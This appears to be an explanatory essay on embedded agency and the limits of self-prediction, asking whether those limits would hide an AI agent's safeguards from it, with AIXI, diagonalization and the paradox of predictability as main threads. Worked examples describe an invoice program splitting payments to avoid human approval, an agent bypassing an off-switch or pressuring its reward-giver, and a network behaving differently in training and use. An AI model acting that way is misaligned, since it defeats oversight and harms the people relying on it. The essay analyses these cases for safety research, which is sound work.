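# Limits on self-prediction and whether they hide an agent's safeguards from it

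## Agents inside the world they model, and the argument about hidden safeguards

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others. Any real agent, such as a person, a robot or a program on a server, is a physical part of the world that it models and acts on. Researchers call this kind of agent an embedded agent. Most theories of rational choice instead place the agent outside the world it acts on, much as a player sits outside a game.

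An embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of the world, because the world contains the agent and its model. In some situations it also cannot correctly predict its own choices. These limits are results in mathematics and computer science, but they matter for AI safety because the devices humans use to control a machine are part of the same world as the machine. It is not obvious, however, that a machine that can only model itself roughly will therefore leave its off-switch out of the model and never work out how to get around it.

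### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference between the two sorts of agent with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes in button presses and gives out pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure only of which game he is playing, so he considers every possible game and rules games out as he plays. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him and, for his purposes, he is indivisible.

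Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Her choice is itself a fact about the environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to compare that action with the actions she doesn't take. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can change or break.

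From Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant draw four marks of an embedded agent:

- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- its parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

They warn that these marks are hard to separate. For example, a large enough environment might contain copies of the agent, making it unclear where the agent's output channel ends.

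No off-switch inside the game can stop Alexei. Emmy's off-switch is an object in her world, as are its wiring and the person ready to press it, and some of these may be attached to her.

### AIXI, the standard outside agent

Alexei has a mathematical counterpart called AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line. It is easier to follow in two, with *x* standing for an observation *o* and a reward *r* taken together:

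$$W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,x_1 \dots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} R \cdot W$$

The agent lives for *m* cycles and is now in cycle *k*. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. The first line gives a weight *W* to each possible history of the agent's life, and the second shows how the agent uses these weights to choose its action.

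- Each *q* is a computer program that might be the world. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the sum in the first line admits only those programs that, when fed the agent's actions, output the observations and rewards in question. A program that contradicts what has already happened drops out.
- The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Short programs count for more: one that is ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.
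- *R*, in the second line, is the total of the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each maximum assumes that it will then take the best action open to it.
- The "arg max" at the front picks out the action with which the best of these futures begins.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI's weighted mixture of programs its "world model". Because the mixture covers every computable environment, AIXI is itself uncomputable. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure can approach the right action through better and better approximations, but no program can compute that action directly.

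AIXI is therefore not one of the programs *q* that it considers. Its actions enter each candidate world as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy (its rule for turning experience into actions). The term refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Hutter had earlier left open the question of whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself.

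### World-models, self-models and safeguards

A world-model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what would follow from each action it could take. For example, a program that pays a company's invoices might use its world-model to predict that a certain supplier will stop deliveries if it is paid late.

The self-model is the part of the world-model that represents the agent itself, including its body, its computation, its future choices and the mechanisms attached to it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cites an early example from robotics, a robot demonstrated by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson in 2006 that continuously inferred the shape of its own body and used the result to recover after damage. The robot needed to model its limbs to do this, but not every transistor.

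A safeguard is a mechanism meant to limit or correct the agent, such as an off-switch, an action filter, a monitor or a human approval step. If the invoice program needs a clerk's approval to send more than £10,000, that approval step is a safeguard. Oversight is the wider arrangement of people and systems that observe the agent and operate its safeguards. In this example, it includes the clerk, her manager and the log they read.

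A coarse model groups many detailed states together and ignores the differences within each group. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, gives the example of a model that contains tables and chairs. "Table" covers an enormous number of arrangements of atoms, and someone laying out a dining room doesn't need to distinguish between them.

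### The argument in steps

The inference from limited self-knowledge to hidden safeguards runs as follows.

1. An embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of itself.
2. Its self-model is therefore coarse.
3. Its safeguards are among the things that a complete self-model would have to include.
4. A coarse self-model may therefore leave the safeguards out.
5. An agent cannot plan around something that its model leaves out, so it cannot plan around its safeguards.

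This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have defended all of it in print, though several writers defend part of it or something similar.

The argument's opening steps have the most support. MIRI argues that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include the agent in full detail, so the self-model would be as big as the whole agent. *Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem*, an essay on a personal website, makes the stronger claim that every self-model has a "diagonal blind spot" which outside evaluators can sometimes see. The essay is a weak source for so broad a claim, and even if the claim holds, the blind spot need not include the off-switch.

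The blog post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* defends step 5. It proposes an AI whose world-model has no concept of "me". Such a system might learn from the news that a research project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without ever concluding that it is that project. On this view, the system would be incapable of manipulation or self-preservation. But the designers have to keep the self out of the model on purpose. In the discussion below the post, its author grants that a system could correctly believe that it is a predictive model running on some unknown hardware, and could then start looking for news stories about AI projects. The author proposes building systems that lack this rough belief, but one commenter replied that nobody knows how.

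*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) contains the formal work closest to the argument. Its hypothetical agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and is designed to maximise only the reward it gets before the door opens. The agent has a prior, a set of starting weights on possible world-models, that penalises memory use and so favours models in which the outside world stands still while the door is shut. The safety result depends on an assumption about how much memory the harmful models would need. An earlier version of the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), reviews evidence for the general idea behind that assumption, that modelling a larger system takes more memory. In this design, scarce memory removes the outside world from the agent's model, but the operator stays because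 the agent has to predict the rewards that the operator types in.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, finds that it is hard to deliberately keep something out of an AI's model. His example is an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of your basement. Because most facts are linked to many others, a system that aims at accuracy everywhere else would probably build something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job. Anyone who expects a safeguard to drop out of an agent's model by itself needs to explain why the agent would not build a similar substitute.

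### The opposing claim

The rival view is that an agent can plan using only a few coarse facts about its oversight. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, distinguishes AI systems from ordinary machinery by their ability to model their own stop mechanisms and act to defeat them.

Such a model can contain very little. If the invoice program has learned that transfers above £10,000 wait for approval and smaller ones do not, it can avoid approval for a £12,000 transfer by sending two payments of £6,000. It doesn't need to know who the clerk is, how the approval software works or what is happening in its own circuits.

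*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a very simple model of oversight in which the agent still has a real decision to make. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot gives a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the human knows whether the action is good or bad and stops it only when it is bad. Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 but expects the human to press the switch by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 9, and bypassing the human is worth 10. The same coarse model of the switch therefore favors waiting in the first case and bypassing the human in the second.

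*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reduces oversight further, to the possibility that humans will override the agent. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overridden, that possibility lowers how well it can expect to achieve almost any goal, so it benefits when an override is less likely. Clark notes disagreement about how common such agents are, and regards it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a loss. These models show that coarse knowledge can be enough for planning, but they are not evidence that a particular system has that knowledge or uses it.

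### From "something is missing" to "the safeguards are missing"

Both sides can accept steps 1 and 2. They disagree about whether a self-model that must lack something must therefore lack the safeguards. A limit on how much a self-model can hold does not by itself determine which details it leaves out. A defender of the argument has to show that the safeguards are a forced omission, meaning detail that the limit on self-modelling makes impossible to include. Size alone does not show this, because the rule about the £10,000 transfers fits into a short sentence, and a system with billions of bytes of memory has room for that sentence even if it has no room for a copy of itself.

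Steps 3 and 4 also have problems. Many safeguards, such as the clerk, are outside the agent, so a limit on self-modelling is no special obstacle to modelling them. Step 5 also needs the safeguards to be absent in fact, but step 4 claims only that they *may* be.

AIXI is a useful test case because its world-model doesn't include AIXI itself. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and a teacher who hands out rewards, and he listed manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among its possible behaviours. AIXI can do this without a self-model, as long as some program *q* describes a teacher who gives more reward under pressure. Its assumptions do, however, exclude the possibility that somebody opens the robot and rewrites its policy. So whether an intervention falls within AIXI's model depends on how it reaches the agent.

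### Three kinds of ignorance

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together three things that an agent may fail to know.

An agent may not know its exact internal state, such as the contents of its memory or the computation it is running. The size argument applies to this kind of ignorance. It also undermines realizability, the assumption that the true world is one of the hypotheses the agent considers.

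An agent may not know what it will choose next, and diagonalization shows that this ignorance is sometimes unavoidable. Diagonalization is a proof method that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a given predictor predicts for it. Vingean reflection is the study of how to reason about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict, often one's own later and more capable self.

An agent may instead not know how its surroundings would respond to each choice, such as what the monitor would report or what the operator would do. It needs this knowledge to plan around a safeguard. The invoice program may know what happens to any transfer above the limit without knowing which invoice it will pay next.

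An agent that already knows what it will choose can have trouble predicting what the alternatives would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, it gives taking the ten a probability of zero. When it then uses the usual formula for conditional probability to work out what would follow from taking the ten, it has to divide zero by zero. An agent that plans this way needs some uncertainty about its own choice.

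A mathematical model of an agent can treat the agent's choices separately from the world's responses, but this is a design choice. Wyeth and Hutter discuss Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and they write its beliefs as separate weights on policies and on environments. They also study "joint AIXI", which treats its actions and percepts as the output of a single process, so each action it takes counts as evidence about its environment. They prove that this way of predicting can fail if an adversary chooses the actions, even in a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. They do not know whether this failure ever occurs when the agent chooses its own actions. After a standard rescaling of the probabilities, the same predictor does learn any deterministic environment of the type they consider.

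## Why a complete model of the world does not fit inside the agent

### Counting states

The simplest reason an embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of its world is that it has too few states. Suppose a world consists of five bits. Two are an agent's memory, and the other three show whether a monitor is running, whether a warehouse is full and whether it is raining. The world has 2⁵ = 32 possible states, but the memory has only 2² = 4. Each state of the memory is compatible with eight states of the world, because the other three bits could have any values.

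An agent with *n* bits of memory in a world of *n* + *m* bits has 2ⁿ memory states for 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ world states, so each memory state is compatible with 2ᵐ world states. Adding memory does not solve this problem, because the memory is part of the world and each new bit also doubles the number of world states.

The agent can do better if its memory reliably matches its surroundings. If it copies the monitor bit and the warehouse bit, and nothing disturbs the copies, only the rain remains unknown. In a world with just two outside bits, it could copy both and correctly record everything outside itself. But it still could not distinguish every state of that world, because in some states one of the copies is wrong, and the agent has no spare memory to detect the error.

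### An observer inside the system

The physicist Thomas Breuer generalized this idea in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), proving that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or partly by chance.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the system contains more than the observer, so that at least two different states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that this holds in the classical case because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system. The second assumption is that the observer's conclusions about the system agree with the observer's own state. For example,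 if a pointer at 7 means that the whole system is in state *w*, then the pointer must be at 7 in state *w*.

*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) describes the setting with two maps. The restriction map *R* takes a state of the whole system and gives the state of the observer within it. The inference map *I* goes the other way, from the observer's state to what the observer concludes about the whole. The theorem then follows by contradiction:

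1. Suppose that the observer can distinguish every state. Then for each state *w* of the whole there is an observer state *r* from which the observer infers exactly *w*, so *I*(*r*) = *w*.
2. The observer's conclusion must agree with its own state, so *R*(*w*) = *r*.
3. Because the system contains more than the observer, there are two different states *w*₁ and *w*₂ with *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂).
4. By step 2, the observer infers *w*₁ and *w*₂ from the same state *r*.
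5. But *I*(*r*) is a single state, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to be the same, which contradicts step 3.

The proof guarantees only that the observer confuses some pair of states. In the five-bit world, those two states might differ only in whether it is raining.

Other researchers reach similar conclusions without relying on size. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly in itself. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2025), in *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws*, construct a simple deterministic theory in which the agent is a physical system like any other and learns about objects by interacting with them. These interactions never let it learn both the position and the momentum of a particle, so it cannot know the particle's complete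 state. All of these results concern exact knowledge, and an agent could know that an off-switch works without knowing the momentum of any particle in it.

### Self-representation in physical systems

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, extend the argument from a system's state to what its parts do. They consider any finite physical system that exchanges information with its surroundings across a boundary. To interpret the bits at the boundary, the system needs a physical standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. They call this standard a quantum reference frame, and it works like a small measuring program built into the system.

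Their theorem is that a system cannot use a reference frame to find out that frame's size or its complete input-output function, meaning its output for every possible input. The system cannot do this for its other frames or for frames in its environment either. The proof for the frame itself is another counting argument. For any frame of interest, reading *m* bits takes more than *m* bits of machinery, so the frame cannot read enough bits to count its own parts.

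Fields and colleagues note that, for classical systems, the theorem follows from an older result by Edward Moore. He showed that no finite series of tests can determine the function computed by a black box, a device that one can examine only through its inputs and outputs. For example, a vending machine that has given the right change a thousand times may have a rule that changes its behaviour on the next sale.

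A system's model is therefore always incomplete, in the sense that the system can receive inputs the model does not predict. Adding a second layer to watch the first does not complete the model. Fields and colleagues conclude that self-models can only be heuristic, meaning rough and practical. They also state that their results do not rule out a system having a self-model or using one to influence its own behaviour.

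The theorem applies equally to a system's models of itself and of its environment. If this kind of incompleteness were enough to hide an off-switch from an agent, it would also hide ordinary objects such as doors and vans, and the agent could not account for anything in its plans.

One of the paper's examples bears on safeguards. During ordinary training, a control mechanism switches a neural network between processing tasks and updating its connection weights. Fields and colleagues argue that the network cannot represent which mode it is in, although an outside observer can tell from its outputs. Whether it can depends on what its inputs reveal. If every training task begins with a header that real tasks lack, a network can learn to respond to the header and so behave differently in training and in use, without any access to the control mechanism.

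### Learning when no hypothesis is true

An agent that cannot know the exact state of the world can still use probabilities. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. The agent's prior gives each hypothesis a starting weight. After each observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

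Realizability holds if the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a starting weight above zero. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent much smaller than its world cannot rely on this. The corresponding condition in game theory, called a grain of truth, is harder to meet because the other players may be predicting the agent in turn.

Part of what makes Bayesian learning useful survives without realizability. Suppose that a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits. A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, and one who gave the event a probability of one half loses one bit. Because the probabilities of successive events multiply, the losses add up. Now let π(*h*) be the starting weight of a hypothesis *h*, and let *h*(*e*) be the probability that it gives to the whole sequence of observations *e*. The Bayesian's own probability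 for *e* is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, so it is at least as large as any one term in the sum:

$$P(e) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,h'(e) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

Taking the logarithm of the inverse of each side gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(e)} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{h(e)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left side is the Bayesian's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of *h*. The Bayesian's loss therefore never exceeds that of *h* by more than log₂(1/π(*h*)) bits, however long the sequence is. For example, if *h* starts with a weight of 1/1024, the Bayesian loses at most 10 bits more than *h*. The bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

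This bound is of little use if all the hypotheses are poor. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads come up one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails forever. The agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, later almost certain of the other, and never settles.

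The agent's probabilities are also badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often things happen. If it gave the two hypotheses equal starting weights and heads are now ten ahead, it gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, although the true chance is one half. The agent never falls more than one bit behind either hypothesis, as the bound guarantees. But each hypothesis loses on average about 0.085 bits per toss more than a predictor that knows the coin is fair, and in the long run the agent's extra loss grows at the same rate.

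Demski and Garrabrant list both failures among the things that can go wrong without realizability. They add that the agent's estimates of simple statistics, such as an average, can be arbitrarily bad, that its estimates of hidden variables can be bad, and that it may fail to identify what causes what.

An error about causes could affect how an agent deals with its oversight. Suppose the invoice program from the earlier example finds that large payments arrive late. They are late because the company's largest supplier uses a slow bank, but in all the program's hypotheses, the cause is the size of the payment. The program will predict delays well as long as it pays in the usual way. But if it splits a large payment to save time, both halves will be late. An agent could misunderstand a safeguard in the same way, and its attempt to get around the safeguard would fail. It would still have made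 the attempt, though, and the failure would give it new evidence.

The bound also covers only predictions, but an agent has to act. AIXI's predictions stay within a fixed loss of any computable predictor's, even if the real world is not computable. But the known proofs that AIXI acts well still assume realizability, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. One shows that AIXI earns the greatest expected reward if its environment is drawn at random from its own prior, a result that is almost true by definition. Another shows that a version with partly random actions eventually acts optimally in any environment that a computer program with access to random numbers could produce.

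### Programs that contain their own description

The claim that an agent cannot contain a complete model of itself has an exception, because a short rule can exactly describe a very large object, and that object can be the agent.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the relevant result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. In modern terms, for any program *T* that takes source code and another input, there is a program *R* that does, on every input, exactly what *T* would do given *R*'s source code and that input. Therefore, if a program can carry out some computation on the source code it is given, there is a program that can carry out the same computation on its own source code.

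The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as this English instruction does:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:* "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole instruction. Programmers call a program built this way a quine. It does not need an endless series of nested copies of itself. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique in their example of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, where the source code of the agent and that of its small universe refer to each other.

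A complete description of an agent's program can therefore fit inside the agent. Two other things do not fit:

- A running record of every detail of its current state. A program with a million bits of source code might use eight billion bits of memory, which is one gigabyte. The source code fits into that memory easily. A full record of the memory would fill all of it and leave no room for the program, and every new entry would change what the program had to record.
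- Everything that follows from the description. Fields and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's source code what function it computes.

The same holds for descriptions of the whole world. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for an agent that has the right hypothesis but cannot work out its predictions, because the theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

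A further objection is that self-reference does not rule out realizability. Suppose the agent runs a program *A*, and a shorter program *A′* always behaves in the same way. The real world then behaves exactly as it would with *A′* in the agent's place, so *W*(*A′*), a program for the world with that substitution, is an exact model of the real world. *A* can contain the whole text of *W*(*A′*) without circularity. The text of the agent's program can be longer than a description of the world that contains it, even though a physical part of the world has to be smaller than the world.

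This objection is sound, because being inside the world does not by itself prevent an agent from having a true hypothesis about it. The agent would still need to include the right program among its hypotheses and work out that program's predictions in time to act, which is very hard in a world as complicated as the real one. The agent also still cannot distinguish every possible state of the world, since an exact model of one world is not a record of which of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states has come about.

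### Learning without the true hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian learning a hypothesis is a single probability distribution. In infra-Bayesianism it is a set *H* of distributions, which can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy π (here a rule for choosing actions, not a prior) by the worst result that the set allows, and picks the policy whose worst result is best:

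$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in H}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

Here μ is one of the distributions in the set, and the last term is the policy's average utility if μ is true. When the agent has several such sets and can learn which of them fit, the theory is meant to guarantee that if the real world belongs to one of the sets, the agent will in the long run do about as well as the best worst-case average utility that any policy can achieve for that set. This still requires a weaker form of realizability, because one of the partial descriptions has to be correct.

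Suppose the invoice program has learned that payments below £10,000 arrive within a day, and has no beliefs about larger ones. Its set then includes worlds in which a payment of £12,000 never arrives. Two payments of £6,000 will arrive within a day in every world in the set, so the program splits the payment. This avoids the clerk who approves large transfers, even though the program's model does not include her.

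An agent can also cope with a world too large to model by continuing to learn and never settling on a final answer. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The world they consider physically contains the agent, can simulate any computer program, and follows the same local rule everywhere. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours. Predicting one cell a single step ahead requires knowing the colours of 9 cells. Predicting it two steps ahead requires 25, and a hundred steps ahead requires 40,401.

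An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells, some of which serve as its inputs, outputs and internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. This limit follows from the agent being part of the world and applies to an agent of any finite size, whereas many earlier studies of limited agents had to impose a cap on memory or computing power.

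The paper then proposes a measure called interactivity. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and let *K*(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest program that does so when it receives *y* as input. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that is predictable from the agent's past. The highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

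No program can compute *K* in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of itself, and score it by how much the learning reduces the error. They prove that an agent seeking a high score is limited by its capacity, and that it scores lower than it could if it stops learning. The claim about stopping follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning is no better than its frozen copy and scores zero. The proof does not show that an agent with a different goal, such as paying invoices on time, must keep learning forever.

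In their experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, so its whole task is to predict itself. They tried two kinds of network for choosing the actions. Deep linear networks, whose layers only scale and add their inputs, maintained high scores and produced a slowly changing wave of actions. ReLU networks also set negative values to zero between layers, which lets them represent more complicated functions, but their scores collapsed and their actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks deeper raised their scores a lot, and making them wider raised their scores slightly.

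The agent in this experiment controlled everything it observed, but its capacity still limited its performance. This shows how hard it can be for a learning system to keep up with its own changing behaviour. The experiment included no monitor or off-switch, and an agent might predict those well even if it predicts itself badly.

### How much room a safeguard takes

In the five-bit world, the agent can copy two of the three outside bits. Two of the three possible pairs include the monitor. Each pair has the same number of states, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as which bits help the agent get what it wants.

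Safeguards take few bits to describe. Recording whether a monitor is running takes one bit, and recording an approval limit in whole thousands of pounds, up to about a million, takes ten. A thousand rules of that size would take 10,000 bits, little more than a millionth of a gigabyte.

The size limit matters more when a safeguard depends on a lot of detail. For example, a monitor might read every bit of the agent's memory and use a complicated calculation to determine which actions to flag. If the monitor runs on a larger computer, it can store a full log of the agent's memory, which the agent has no room for. The agent may then be unable to predict exactly what the monitor will flag. It could still know that the monitor exists and learn how often it flags actions and which kinds it usually flags.

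## Why an agent cannot always predict its own choices

Even an agent with plenty of memory can be unable to predict its own choices. If it uses a prediction of its choice to decide, it can do the opposite of what was predicted. Diagonalization turns this observation into a theorem that covers every possible predictor.

### The diagonal proof

Let *P* be any program that tries to predict other programs. It reads a program's source code and outputs 1 if it predicts that the program will output 1, or 0 if it predicts that the program will output 0. For the invoice program, 1 could mean paying an invoice today and 0 could mean holding it until tomorrow. The proof builds a program *D* that defeats *P*:

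1. *D* obtains its own source code. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program that does this exists.
2. *D* runs *P* on that source code.
3. If *P* outputs 1, *D* outputs 0. If *P* outputs 0, *D* outputs 1.

If *P* predicts that *D* will pay, *D* holds the invoice. If *P* predicts that *D* will hold the invoice, *D* pays. If *P* runs forever, *D* waits forever for its prediction. So *P* either predicts *D*'s choice incorrectly or never gives a prediction. This works for any *P*, so no program correctly predicts every program.

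An agent cannot predict its own choice between two options if it consults its own method of prediction, *P*, before choosing and then does the opposite of what *P* predicts. Either prediction will be wrong, even if the agent knows its own source code perfectly and knows that it always does the opposite of what *P* predicts.

The theorem shows that for each predictor there is some program it fails to predict. No single program defeats all predictors, so the theorem does not imply that some agent is unpredictable to everyone. If *P* gives an answer about *D*, a second predictor can run *P* on *D*'s code, reverse the answer and be right about *D*, though some other program will defeat this second predictor. The proof assumes that *P* gives a fixed answer, so a device that can randomise, such as a reflective oracle, avoids the contradiction.

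### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing used the same construction to prove that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Undecidability everywhere?* presents the proof as an argument against a universal predictor called PREDICT. If PREDICT existed, one could write a program that runs PREDICT on itself, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. PREDICT would be wrong about this program, so PREDICT cannot exist.

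Predicting choices in general is at least as hard as the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. For any program *R*, we can write a new program that runs *R* and then outputs 1, so it outputs 1 only if *R* stops. A predictor that could always tell whether a program will output 1, output 0 or never output anything would therefore solve the halting problem. *Physical unknowables* applies this reasoning to physics to show that no general method can forecast every deterministic system that is powerful enough to run any program.

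Most real decisions have a deadline, so the halting problem matters less for them. If the invoice program has to choose by noon, anyone can find out whether it has chosen by waiting until noon. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that applies to decisions with deadlines. For any deterministic predictor with a guaranteed maximum running time, the paper constructs a laboratory experiment whose result the predictor gets wrong. The experiment's controller runs the predictor on a description of that same experiment, then makes the experiment record the opposite of what the predictor predicted.

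In the proposed optical version, a single photon passes through an interferometer and reaches one of two detectors. The predictor forecasts which detector will click. The controller then adjusts the phase in one arm of the interferometer so that the photon reaches the other detector. In an ideal device this works every time, so quantum randomness is not the reason the prediction fails.

The theorem applies only if the forecast can affect a control setting before the experiment records its result. Wani and colleagues call a design that blocks this route "Gödel-safe", after the logician Kurt Gödel. A laboratory with such a design may still log the description of an experiment or use it to set up later runs. Blocking the route removes this obstacle to prediction, but the predictor still has to be good enough to get the answer right.

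### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers came to the same problem through physics. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes how Karl Popper challenged this idea in 1950, arguing, partly on the basis of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Popper also argued that once a system learns about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to predict itself.

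Donald MacKay later applied the idea to people. He argued that even if the brain works like clockwork and a computer can predict a person's decision without disturbing the brain, learning the prediction changes the brain it was based on. Takács imagines a man, Peter, who reads a prediction of his own decision on a monitor. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his decision with certainty, because he can always contradict the prediction.

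But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. When there are two options, an agent's choice can depend on the prediction it receives in only four ways:

| The agent's rule | Choice if the prediction is 0 | Choice if the prediction is 1 | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do as predicted | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | Neither |

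Only the last rule makes a correct announcement impossible. Peter may read that he will vote for a certain party, think it over and vote for that party anyway. The paradox therefore requires an agent that acts against the prediction, not just one that is affected by it.

Michael Scriven described an agent of this kind in 1965. It has the same information and computing ability as the predictor, so it works out the prediction without being told and then does the opposite. David Lewis and his co-author Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without justification, that the predictor and the agent could both have enough time to finish their calculations.

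A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose the predictor has *x* seconds and the agent has *y* seconds. To simulate the agent's whole calculation, the predictor needs at least one second more than the agent has. To simulate the predictor's whole calculation, the agent needs at least one second more than the predictor has. Then

$$x \ge y + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad y \ge x + 1$$

Together these give *x* ≥ *x* + 2, which is impossible. Either side can finish with enough extra time, but not both. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* reaches the related conclusion that every universal predictor is too slow to predict its own actions.

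Lewis and Richardson's reply does not work against a simpler version in which the predictor has to reveal its prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When given a prediction of which light it will turn on, the box turns on the other one. Suppose the predictor must enter its prediction at 11:59 and the box turns on a light at noon. Even with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of how the box works, the predictor will be wrong. The box only has to reverse one answer within a minute, so it doesn't have to outpace the predictor.

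A device like this is called a counterpredictive system. The paradox of predictability is the puzzle of how, in a world where the past determines the future, such a device could defeat a predictor that knows everything.

### The dispute over its source

Interest in the paradox revived in 2010, when Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers published a new analysis. According to Takács, they argue that the paradox arises only when a predictor inside the universe reveals its prediction to a system that then acts against it. This predictor has to produce a physical event, such as pressing a button, which helps to cause the result. A predictor outside the universe could correctly predict what the box will do, because the box could not respond to the prediction.

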